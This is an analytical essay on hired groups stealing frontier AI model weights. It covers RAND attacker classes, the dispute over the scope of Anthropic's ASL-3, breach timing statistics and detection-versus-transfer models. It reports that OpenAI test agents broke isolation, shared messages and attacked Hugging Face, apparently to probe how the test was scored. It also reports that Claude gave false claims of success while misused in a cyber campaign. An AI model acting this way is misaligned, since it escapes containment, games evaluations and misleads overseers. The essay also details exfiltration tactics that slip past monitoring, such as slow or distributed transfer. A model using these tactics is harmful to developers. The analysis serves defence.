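RSA could still make the stolen seeds useless by issuing new tokens. This was a huge job, as eWEEK reported that some 40 million tokens and 250 million software versions were in use in 2009, across more than 25,000 organisations. *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) reports that RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, offered replacements to "virtually every customer we have", although ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) describes a narrower offer. The offer came about three months after the break-in, once RSA had confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Former RSA executives now dispute that link for lack of evidence, as Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach* notes. An AI developer has no comparable way to disable a stolen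 copy of its model. The seeds were also far smaller than a frontier model, and a single customer's seeds would have been valuable on their own.

The theft of a Microsoft signing key, discovered in 2023, involved an even smaller secret. A group that Microsoft links to China used the key to forge login tokens and read email at about 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained it. Old copies of a model are a similar danger, since people forget them while they remain just as usable. But the key was valuable only because Microsoft's systems accepted it. The State Department noticed traces of its use in the department's logs, and Microsoft could then block it. Someone who runs a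 stolen model on private machines leaves no traces in the developer's logs.

Source code seems closer to weights, because it is also a company's main product in digital form and works on other people's computers. In October 2025 the American networking company F5 disclosed that state-linked intruders had taken some of the source code for its BIG-IP products, along with information about unfixed flaws. F5 couldn't recall the code any more than a developer could recall weights, but it could release fixes that made the stolen information about flaws less useful. The intruders had kept their access for a long time, which makes sense because programmers change source code every day. A few files of source code can also be valuable without the rest. In both respects F5's loss was more like a theft of documents than a theft of weights.

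The robbery of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025, best matches the pace of a hit-and-run theft. The FBI blamed North Korea. The operation took 17 days, starting on 4 February, when the intruders compromised a developer's computer at the company behind Bybit's wallet software. Two days before the theft, they altered the software so that Bybit's staff would approve what looked like a normal transfer. The thieves had picked one target in advance and had no need to return, and Bybit could not reverse the transfer.

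Still, Bybit knew almost immediately that it had been robbed, because the money was gone. The thieves then had to move it through a public ledger, where investigators could follow much of it and other companies could freeze a little. The owner of a copied model still has the original and may notice nothing, and no ledger records where the copy goes. Bybit's thieves also needed only one approved transaction. The amount of data they had to move was no obstacle for them or, as far as is known, for the intruders at RSA, Microsoft and F5, so these cases provide no evidence about how much the large size of model weights, the difference that most helps a model's owner, hinders theft.

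### What carries over from ordinary espionage

Most of these differences arguably concern the last few hours of a theft. Before that, an intruder has to get in, and the methods are much the same whatever the target is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tested this indirectly when they extended RAND's work on weights to algorithmic insights. Of the 44 attack vectors in their catalogue, 38 come from RAND's report on weights. The six new ones are surveillance from outside the company, surveillance inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, risks from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

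The experts consulted thought that even amateurs could use several of the vectors, including exposed passwords, wrong settings, deceived employees and compromised software components, which work mainly because the defender has made a mistake. Workshop participants ranked human intelligence, meaning the recruitment or manipulation of people, as the most serious threat. The panel had only 20 people, including three specialists in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research, so the ranking is better treated as an informed opinion than a measurement. But Icefog's emails and i-Soon's alleged break-ins lend it some support, and someone trying to steal weights could use the same methods to gain initial access.

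The second part of the objection is that a thief will also want code and know-how. Weights give the thief a working capability immediately, whereas an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained the method before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made all its later models more useful if it had enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply the method. Insights can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years.

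Almost every row of the table is different for insights. They are numerous and often tiny, each can be useful without the others, and new ones keep appearing, so an intruder benefits from staying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that insights have no natural "size defense". In their example, the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

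Weights contain only some of this knowledge. Banerjee thinks they reveal the model's architecture and little else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief might be able to extract secrets by questioning the model. But Banerjee also expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's secrets too. This is plausible even for a brief operation, because the software that runs a large model efficiently would save the thief a lot of work and is far smaller than the weights.

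Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), one for each of the same five classes of attacker. Each level assumes the company already has the corresponding protection for its weights.

| Level | How the company divides up its knowledge | Examples of other new measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Software that detects intrusions on important machines |
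| ISL2 | Teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it | Exit procedures for departing staff; encrypted devices |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | No personal devices for research; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Isolated networks; strict travel rules; shielded rooms |
| ISL5 | Nobody works across the most sensitive compartments | Cleared staff; no remote work; living quarters on site |

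The higher levels disrupt a company's work more than the equivalent levels for weights, because they restrict what people can say, where they can travel and whom they can work with. Experts disagreed about whether the higher levels are worth this disruption. Some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds questioned the more elaborate physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states.

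Some of these measures would work much better than others against a group that breaks in and leaves quickly. Monitoring for unusual behaviour and compulsory holidays, which ISL4 uses to expose irregularities while someone is away, may need weeks or months to reveal a dishonest employee. Compartments work immediately, because an intruder with one stolen account can reach only what its owner could.

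## Who could carry out such an operation

RAND's classes describe operations rather than organisations. A well-known criminal gang is running an OC2 operation when it attacks thousands of companies indiscriminately, but an OC3 operation when it spends several months and several hundred thousand dollars on one company. To classify a hired group's operation, a defender has to consider all the resources available for that job, including what the client provides.

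A hired group on its own most likely belongs in OC3, the class where RAND puts industrial espionage organisations. Icefog's team was probably about the right size for that class. Hidden Lynx came closer to the size of an OC4 team, but it spread its people over many targets.

A state client can give such a group much of what it lacks, including zero-days, intercepts of the target's communications, information about which employees have debts, and protection from the police at home. The client government could help without treating the theft as a national priority, since RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

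It is less certain whether a state would share its best tools with a contractor. A zero-day loses most of its value once someone notices it in use, and i-Soon's leaked files show that contractors can be bad at keeping secrets. The most likely arrangement may be an OC3 team with one or two OC4 advantages, which RAND's single scale doesn't capture well.

### What the state's help changes

RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each of the 38 attack vectors. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

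| Attack vector | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ready access to many zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Wiretaps and eavesdropping | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first two rows are the same for OC3 and OC4. The experts think a competent private team can already deceive or bribe employees about as well as a state can. Across the full list, going from OC3 to OC4 leaves 14 scores unchanged, raises 18 by one point and six by two points. Those six are for ready access to many zero-days, less secure copies, wiretaps, getting past physical access controls, planting a job candidate, and putting pressure on the company through other organisations.

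Most of the six are useful before the intrusion begins, for instance to find out where the weights are and who can access them. State help might therefore make an intrusion shorter as well as more likely to succeed.

The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, so the chances against a well-defended AI developer should be lower. Success means only that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights, and a real theft would need several such steps. Each score also describes the most capable attacker in its class, so an OC3 score may not apply to everyone in that class, which includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees in RAND's grouping.

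These estimates are also expert judgements, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, about physical access and human intelligence, and in particular about ready access to many zero-days. Five of the six vectors with the biggest jumps are in these disputed areas. The estimate that a hired group can break into an ordinary company is therefore better supported than the estimate of how much a state would add.

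RAND suspects that the scores are too low for advanced attackers, partly because most of their operations never become public. It also warns against judging an attack by the cost of developing it from scratch. A group that has already built or bought its tools can reuse them cheaply, so a contractor with many past clients may be able to do far more than one client's fee alone would cover.

### Which attackers the developers plan for

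Developers that publish security standards usually name the attackers they aim to stop. The best-documented example is Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company described more than 100 security controls, aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers.

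According to the policy text quoted by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, ASL-3 covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, non-targeted techniques. It excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days.

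A contractor stealing a chosen model for a state could fit either list. It is in scope if it counts as a criminal group or a corporate espionage team, but out of scope if it counts as part of a state programme, because the programme has targeted Anthropic specifically. The exception for about ten non-state groups does little to settle this, since a team like Icefog, which apparently operated without zero-days, would not be among them.

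The most natural reading is probably that scope depends on the client, so an operation for a government is out of scope. But a defender usually can't tell who the client is during an intrusion, or even for years afterwards. The same ten people could attack in the same way for a rival company one month and a ministry the next, and Anthropic would have promised to withstand only the first attack. A contractor that stole a model without a client, hoping to sell it, would be in scope until it found a government buyer.

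Anthropic made the exclusion because it expected the model to add little to the harm these attackers could already do. This is reasonable if the thief is a large state that keeps the model to itself, but less so if the thief is a contractor, which might sell its copy to a less capable client.

The policy also excluded some insiders, but until May 2025 these were only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes). Eight days later, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

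ASL-3 was not equivalent to RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access, such as a senior member of the research team. ASL-3 promised only "robust controls" against insiders without such access.

### The dispute over ASL-3

In November 2025 Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which committed it to protecting against corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google already ran Claude in many of their data centres, and Microsoft had just agreed to do the same. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered the company's espionage team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the inference servers. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He also pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on the extra protections data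 centres would need, most of which were not yet standard practice.

Habryka guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team able to carry out such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. His complaint was that Anthropic's actions did not match a specific promise in the policy, not that a theft was likely.

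Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the threat Habryka described was out of scope because of the May 2025 change about insiders. He added that his main concern at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups, and that he would push for clearer text in the next version.

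Much of the argument was then about whether people at a cloud company can be "insiders" of Anthropic, and Habryka and Karnofsky did not reach agreement. Habryka estimated that the broad reading, which counts such people as insiders, would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with that authorisation, although the policy referred to access to the systems, and he said he wasn't sure why. Habryka answered that most data-centre managers are not authorised to use the weights, so under this narrower meaning they would not be insiders and the promise would still apply to them.

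A third commenter defended the cloud companies' security. The commenter wrote that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can reach customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

The exchange is good evidence that the policy was ambiguous, since an Anthropic employee could not explain part of its wording. But nobody in it published a test of the machines that hold Claude, so it is weak evidence about whether a thief would succeed.

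For a hired group, whether a cloud provider's technician counts as an insider matters mainly when the client is private. Suppose a contractor working for a rival company bribes such a technician. On the broad reading, the technician is an insider and the theft is out of scope, but on Habryka's reading, Anthropic has promised to prevent it. If the client is a state, the theft is out of scope on either reading, because the policy also excludes state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising insiders.

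Another commenter objected more generally that criminals typically break in by taking over an employee's account. If the exclusion covers a large share of the technical staff, it is hard to see how Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime, as it still claimed. Anthropic may have meant to exclude only employees who knowingly help a thief, but its definition depends on an employee's access.

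### What the policies have become

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI. The February 2026 version dropped that approach on the grounds that a company that slows down alone may let less careful rivals take the lead.

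Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. At this threshold, it recommends that the industry stop theft from making individuals and relatively small teams much more dangerous, which it says will probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft". A hired group may be small, but its theft is planned, so it is again unclear whether the recommendation covers such a group.

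The recommendations are much stricter for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind, or that could automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which should withstand a contractor with substantial state help. But it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unconditionally on its own. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help develop new weapons. For models that could automate research, the plan includes ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic had launched by April 2026, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

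The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give significant help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. By RAND's definitions, SL2 is not meant to stop an OC3 group, so the protection recommended for a model that is very good at hacking is not meant to stop a hired team. A company can do more than its framework recommends, and Google has defended itself against state attackers for many years.

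The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly lists types of control, such as access management and layered defences, and does not use RAND's classes. It does not make clear whether OpenAI expects to withstand a contractor working for a state. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its own agents attacked another company.

### How AI tools enlarge a small group

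RAND's attacker classes are based partly on how much skilled labour an attacker has, and AI systems can now do some of that labour. In 2024 RAND marked several scores, including the one for deceiving staff, as liable to change very quickly.

In the first well-known case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, a group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude's output included false claims of success, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it and closing accounts.

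The estimate comes from the company whose product was involved, and outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for anyone to check it. GTG-1002 apparently already had state backing, so the case suggests that a state can do the same work with fewer people, but it doesn't show that a criminal gang can match a state.

Tests give a clearer measure of how fast the tools are improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, it reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten. However, the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.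 The results are therefore better evidence of how quickly an AI system can cross a poorly guarded network than of whether it could cross a well-guarded one unnoticed.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

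Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI determined that its own agents were probably responsible. The case shows that AI agents can carry out a hit-and-run intrusion against a real technology company, and that even the organisation running them may take days to realise it. It is weaker evidence about hired groups, because OpenAI was testing some of the most capable models on its own computers, and few contractors could run 700 such agents at once.

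A contractor that rents a model from a developer also risks being noticed, as GTG-1002 was. Open-weight models avoid that risk, and Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months on average. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, small groups will get each advance a few months late and without anyone monitoring how they use it.

However, AI tools probably won't move a group all the way up RAND's scale. Among the six vectors where OC4 has the largest advantage over OC3, AI could plausibly help a small team find more zero-days and locate forgotten copies of the weights. It would do much less to help the team tap a telephone network, get past guards or put pressure on a company through its partners. A contractor with good AI tools may therefore come close to OC4 in the purely digital part of an operation but still need a state's help with the rest.

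Actual breaches also show less effect from AI than the tests might suggest. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, said in *M-Trends 2026* that it did not consider the breaches of 2025 to be the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from familiar human and organisational failures. Mandiant investigates many serious incidents, so its assessment is a useful check on alarming individual cases. But it covers the year before AISI's results and the Hugging Face attack, and investigators can't always tell whether an intruder used AI.

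### A forecast of weight theft

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) tried to predict when attackers would overtake developers' defences. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research, and adapts RAND's security levels to make them more precise. A company reaches a given level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing them in under two months. This is stricter than RAND's "can likely thwart", and the time limit makes it unusually well suited to brief intrusions.

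Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 at the end of 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. His main reason was the risk from insiders, since he assumed that around 1,000 employees at the leading companies worked with the weights. He expected little improvement in 2025 and a move to level 3 in 2026. In the scenario, China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027, and the developer responds by moving to level 4. Getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year, even with the US government treating it as a top priority.

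These predictions rest on Dean's judgement and on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. One poll showed a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Attendees may be more worried than other security professionals. Dean describes many of the predictions as highly uncertain.

The predicted date of the theft has not yet arrived, and no comparable theft was publicly known by early October 2026. Dean assumed that Chinese companies were about six months behind, close to Epoch AI's average of seven. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026. That September, American agencies still described six separate companies, although the early stages of a merger might not be visible from outside.

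Anthropic moved sooner on security than Dean expected. A month after Dean's forecast, it announced preliminary limits on outgoing data, and Dean had called restricting high-bandwidth connections the main challenge of level 3. But ASL-3 did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, and Dean had rated the company at level 2 because of the access such insiders had, so the announcement does not show that the rating was wrong.

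It is also doubtful that the industry reached level 3 in 2026. No developer has published an independent test that would settle the question. The Hugging Face attack is a bad sign for OpenAI, because agents that were meant to be contained could reach another company's systems. The failure was in containing software rather than protecting weights, but both depend on controlling what leaves the network.

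In Dean's scenario, a state steals the model for itself, without hiring a group to do it. By his definitions, a company at level 3 should stop a contractor working alone but might well fail to stop the same contractor with a state's help. He also assumes that the US government would learn of the theft within a month, but a hit-and-run group could have delivered the model to its client by then.

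## The race between theft and detection

Whether a group can deliver a stolen model before anyone notices depends on how quickly it works inside the developer's network. The intruder first searches for the machines that hold the weights, then gains access through an account or a flaw that allows copying, and finally transfers the file out. Advance knowledge shortens the search and access phases but does little to speed up the transfer, because the intruder still has to move several terabytes.

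### Where advance knowledge comes from

Insiders are the most direct source because they may know where the copies are and already be able to read them, which can cut search and access to minutes. If the company has closed a former employee's accounts, that person can help mainly with the search, and their knowledge goes out of date as the company rearranges its systems. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), malicious insiders accounted for 6% of the 2025 intrusions whose starting point was known. Most of these insiders were North Koreans who had got IT jobs under false or stolen identities, but criminals also bribed employees and contractors for their logins.

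A supplier's access can help attackers in both phases. Attackers got in through a compromised third party in 5% of the intrusions. Mandiant describes a suspected Iranian group that used stolen credentials to log in to a virtual desktop the target had set up for a supplier. The group bypassed the limits on what the desktop could run and moved into the target's own network. A contractor that maintains an AI developer's servers could give attackers a similar way in.

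An attacker learns less from published research, but reading it leaves no trace on the developer's systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect weights being smuggled out in a model's answers, and mentions that Anthropic, where one of the authors works, limits outgoing data. An attacker could learn from this which controls to expect, but not where any copy of the weights is stored. Publication also lets outside researchers look for weaknesses in the method, so it probably helps the defender on balance.

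A thief can use an earlier, quiet intrusion to learn the layout of a network. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations, and in many of those the thieves had taken credentials and network information that would help them go further. Ransomware gangs read companies' internal documentation to learn where the backups were and how they were encrypted, and a thief could find the weights the same way. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup needs only a small key to decrypt it, so the systems that hold the keys need as much protection as the weights.

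Finally, a group can buy access to a network. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, reports that 10% of all intrusions and 30% of ransomware attacks started from a foothold left by another group (Kutscher, 2026). The ransomware share was double that of 2024. According to Mandiant, gangs typically offer 20% to 50% of their profits for such access. It may only get them into one ordinary machine, so a group that wants weights would avoid the initial break-in but still have to find the weights.

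The group can learn much of this without any activity on the developer's network. RAND's advice to expect a well-informed attacker therefore means planning as though the search takes almost no time.

### Long preparation before a brief theft

Two thefts of model weights can look identical on the day the weights leave, even when the intrusions that led to them were very different. In one, the whole intrusion, from initial access to the end of the transfer, takes hours or days.

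A ransomware case that Mandiant investigated in 2025 began at about this pace. A user's browser downloaded a malicious program from a compromised website. About 70 minutes later, that program installed a tool belonging to a second gang, whose operators began working by hand about 45 minutes after that. They collected passwords, spread through the network and stole terabytes of data using ordinary cloud file-synchronisation software, then destroyed the backups and encrypted the machines. Mandiant doesn't say how long the transfer took, but the stolen data was comparable in size to a frontier model's weights.

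In the other kind of theft, the intruder has already been inside the network for months. Mandiant describes a suspected Chinese group that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and stayed in its victims' networks for an average of 393 days. The group collected valid credentials so that its activity looked like that of system administrators. With such access, a group could find the weights, wait for the developer to finish a new model and copy it in an afternoon.

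If an intruder prepares for months, the defender has that time to find the foothold, so regular searches for hidden intruders are worthwhile. In a brief operation, only controls already running when the intruder arrives can help. The two patterns can also combine, as when a group buys a year-old foothold. The group is inside only briefly, but the developer had a year before the sale to find the foothold and prevent the theft.

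### A simple model and its flaw

If a defender has the same independent chance, p, of catching an intruder each day, the intruder's chance of going unnoticed for T days is (1 − p)^T. When p is 5%, a 30-day operation succeeds about 21% of the time and a three-day operation about 86% of the time. In this model, cutting the time inside from a month to three days makes success about four times as likely.

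Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 was 14 days, which a constant chance of detection of about 4.8% a day would produce. That is close to the 5% figure, but the rest of Mandiant's data does not fit a constant chance. At 4.8% a day, defenders would discover 29% of intrusions within a week and almost none after six months. Mandiant reports 41.5% within a week and nearly 12% after more than six months, so some intrusions are evidently much easier to notice than others.

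This matters when comparing long and short operations. If 5% of companies would notice an intruder on the first day and the rest never would, the average chance of discovery on the first day is still 5%, but a thief who stays for 30 days is just as likely to escape notice as one who stays for three.

A bigger flaw is that the simple model holds p constant, when p depends on what the intruder is doing. Copying terabytes is much easier to detect than waiting. Suppose a quiet day carries a 0.6% risk of discovery, roughly the constant rate that would give Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage, and a noisy day of searching, trying logins and copying carries a 40% risk, an illustrative figure. A group that arrives unprepared and needs three noisy days succeeds about 22% of the time (0.6³). A group that prepares quietly for 30 days and then needs only one noisy day succeeds about 50% of the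 time (0.994³⁰ × 0.6). The simple model, at 5% a day, reverses the ranking, giving the unprepared group 86% and the patient one 20%.

Thieves lower their risk of being caught by spending less time on the steps likely to be noticed. A patient group may do this as well as a fast one, so a shorter stay is not always safer.

How easily a defender can detect the copying depends on what normally happens around the weights. Rinberg and colleagues identify two advantages for the defender. Weights are large, and a machine that runs a model does predictable work, mostly matrix multiplication and processing text. The attacker's main advantage is that customers expect to send a huge number of requests to the model every day. The answers often total hundreds of gigabytes of outgoing data a day, and a thief may be able to hide stolen weights among them. A thief can also copy more slowly to make detection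 harder, but the theft then takes longer.

### Transfer against detection plus response

A theft succeeds if the transfer ends before the defender has both noticed the intruder and stopped the data. Counting from the first access, the condition is:

search + access + transfer < detection + response

Detection time is the time until a person or program recognises what is happening. Response time is the time from then until the data stops flowing. The simple model is a special case in which response time is zero and discovery is equally likely every day.

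Suppose a well-informed group needs two hours to reach the weights and ten hours to copy them. The defender notices five hours after the first access, by which time the group has copied 30% of the file. If the response takes eight hours, the group finishes copying an hour before the defender can cut off access. If the response takes three hours, the group gets 60% of the file, which is probably of little use alone, but if it gets back in later it needs only the remaining 40%. The margin can be very narrow; by one account, RSA was only seconds too late to save its seeds.

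Both terms on the right-hand side are easy to underestimate. An alarm is useless until somebody reads it, and Mandiant describes security teams that get so many minor alerts that they stop paying attention or close them in bulk without proper analysis. The response may also be expensive. Fast-moving ransomware attacks have often forced companies to disconnect their own login systems, which stops the business as well as the attack. An employee who has to decide at three in the morning whether to take a paid service offline may well hesitate while the transfer continues. Deciding beforehand who may shut the service down, or letting software do it automatically, removes some of that delay.

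A thief with advance knowledge can cut the time needed for search and access almost to zero, but the developer can set a minimum time for the transfer by capping the rate of outgoing data. The transfer is the most useful of the three phases to control because the cap works the same way however much the thief knows.

### What the published timings measure

Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026), another American security company, drew its figures for the same year from the work of its own threat hunters and intelligence analysts. Most of the timings in the table concern criminals, and each timing measures a different interval.

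| Measure | Result for 2025 | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, all intrusions | 14 days | First sign of the intruder | Discovery |
| Median dwell time, espionage | 122 days | First sign of the intruder | Discovery |
| Median hand-off between criminal groups | 22 seconds | First group's access | Second group's access |
| Average criminal breakout time | 29 minutes | First access | Move to another machine |
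| Fastest breakout time | 27 seconds | First access | Move to another machine |
| Fastest start of data theft that CrowdStrike reported | Within 4 minutes | First access | Data starts to leave |

None of these intervals ends when a transfer finishes, which is what a developer would need to know to apply the condition above.

The median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14, and Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to long-term espionage and the North Korean IT workers, who also had a median of 122 days. The median was nine days when a company's own staff discovered the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider such as the police told the company. In 14% of cases the company learned from the attackers, usually through a ransom note, after a median of seven days. These cases probably pull the overall median below the median for quiet thefts, since someone who has secretly copied a model has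 no reason to send a note.

The 22-second median hand-off measures how fast one program can install another. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours, because the first group often had to find a buyer for its access. Now the first group frequently installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. In the ransomware case above, the second gang's operators did not begin working until 45 minutes after the hand-off. The faster hand-off is still bad for defenders, because an alert that looks minor may already involve a more dangerous group.

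CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The average covers only what the company calls eCrime, so it doesn't measure how fast state groups move. Reaching a second machine in an ordinary company is also much easier than reaching the weights of a well-guarded model. In the four-minute case, data began to leave after four minutes, but CrowdStrike doesn't say how much was taken. CrowdStrike sells software for detecting intrusions, and short times help it sell that software, but there is no obvious reason to doubt that the figures describe the attacks it saw.

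Still, neither company's data can show how often brief thefts succeed unnoticed, because the data include dwell times only for intrusions that somebody discovered. If victims noticed five out of 100 two-day thefts, those five would enter the statistics with short dwell times and make detection look quick. The published figures would be the same if victims noticed five out of 1,000. A falling median dwell time could mean that defenders are getting faster, or that the quietest intruders are leaving before anyone finds them.

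Even if a brief theft is discovered, it may look like a long one. Mandiant defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present before detection, but it describes the longest cases as those discovered more than six months after the first evidence of malicious activity. Counted from first evidence to discovery, a thief who left after two days but whose traces were found months later would appear to have stayed for months.

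By then, investigators may also be unable to tell what the thief took. Mandiant says that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and that detailed records from security software on individual machines typically last seven to 30 days. Some intruders also delete logs. Mandiant found no evidence of data theft in 60% of its investigations, which can mean that nobody took anything or that the evidence was gone. Few machines hold a developer's weights, so keeping their access and network logs for several years should cost much less than keeping them for a whole company.

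A hired group stealing a chosen model would not match either company's typical case very well. Kutscher describes a split in 2025 between criminals, who aimed for speed, and espionage groups, who aimed to keep their access. The hired group would choose its target as an espionage group does but work on a criminal gang's timetable. The espionage median of 122 days comes mostly from groups that wanted to stay, so it is not evidence that state-backed thieves are slow.

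A developer can get better numbers for its own systems by testing them. The short edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends hiring testers to imitate current attackers and measuring how long the security team takes to detect them and respond. The developer then knows how many intrusions took place, including the ones nobody noticed. The results depend on how well the testers imitate a real thief, and a company that runs two tests a year will get only a rough estimate of its failure rate.

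### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts of weights by speed.

A fast theft finishes before people can intervene. In one example, an intruder controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each at the same time. For a one-terabyte model, that is only 100 megabytes per server, which might not look unusual on any one of them. Stopping such a theft depends on controls that act without staff, mainly automatic shutdown and caps on the total data leaving all the servers combined.

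An intermediate theft takes days or weeks. Rinberg and colleagues expect incident-response teams to be able to detect it and possibly intervene. Good monitoring, long log retention and a practised team make the most difference for thefts of this length.

A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may no longer be worth having by the time the copy is complete. The developer therefore doesn't necessarily have to catch the thief, as long as the leak stays slow enough. Epoch AI estimates that free models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, so a copy that takes eight months to assemble offers most buyers little.

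The boundaries depend on the developer. A two-day theft is fast if the security team needs three days to act on an alarm over a holiday weekend, but intermediate if the team acts within the hour. Developers can move the other boundary too. Rinberg and colleagues argue that any working detector forces the thief either to go quickly and risk discovery or to go slowly enough to stay hidden. They designed their own method, which checks a model's answers for hidden data, to limit undetected theft, and estimate that it would make such a leak at least 100 times slower.

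That choice is particularly awkward for a hit-and-run group. It has a client waiting and plans to be gone within weeks, so it can't easily use a leak that takes a year. If a developer makes slow theft the only way to avoid detection, a brief intrusion becomes much less attractive, although the group might leave a hidden leak running after it leaves.

### Secrecy about the layout

Telling as few people as possible where the weights are takes little effort, and it probably forces an outsider who has bought access to a random laptop to search for longer. It does nothing against an insider, a bribed contractor or someone who has already read the internal documentation, and these are the people most likely to give attackers a plan for a targeted intrusion.

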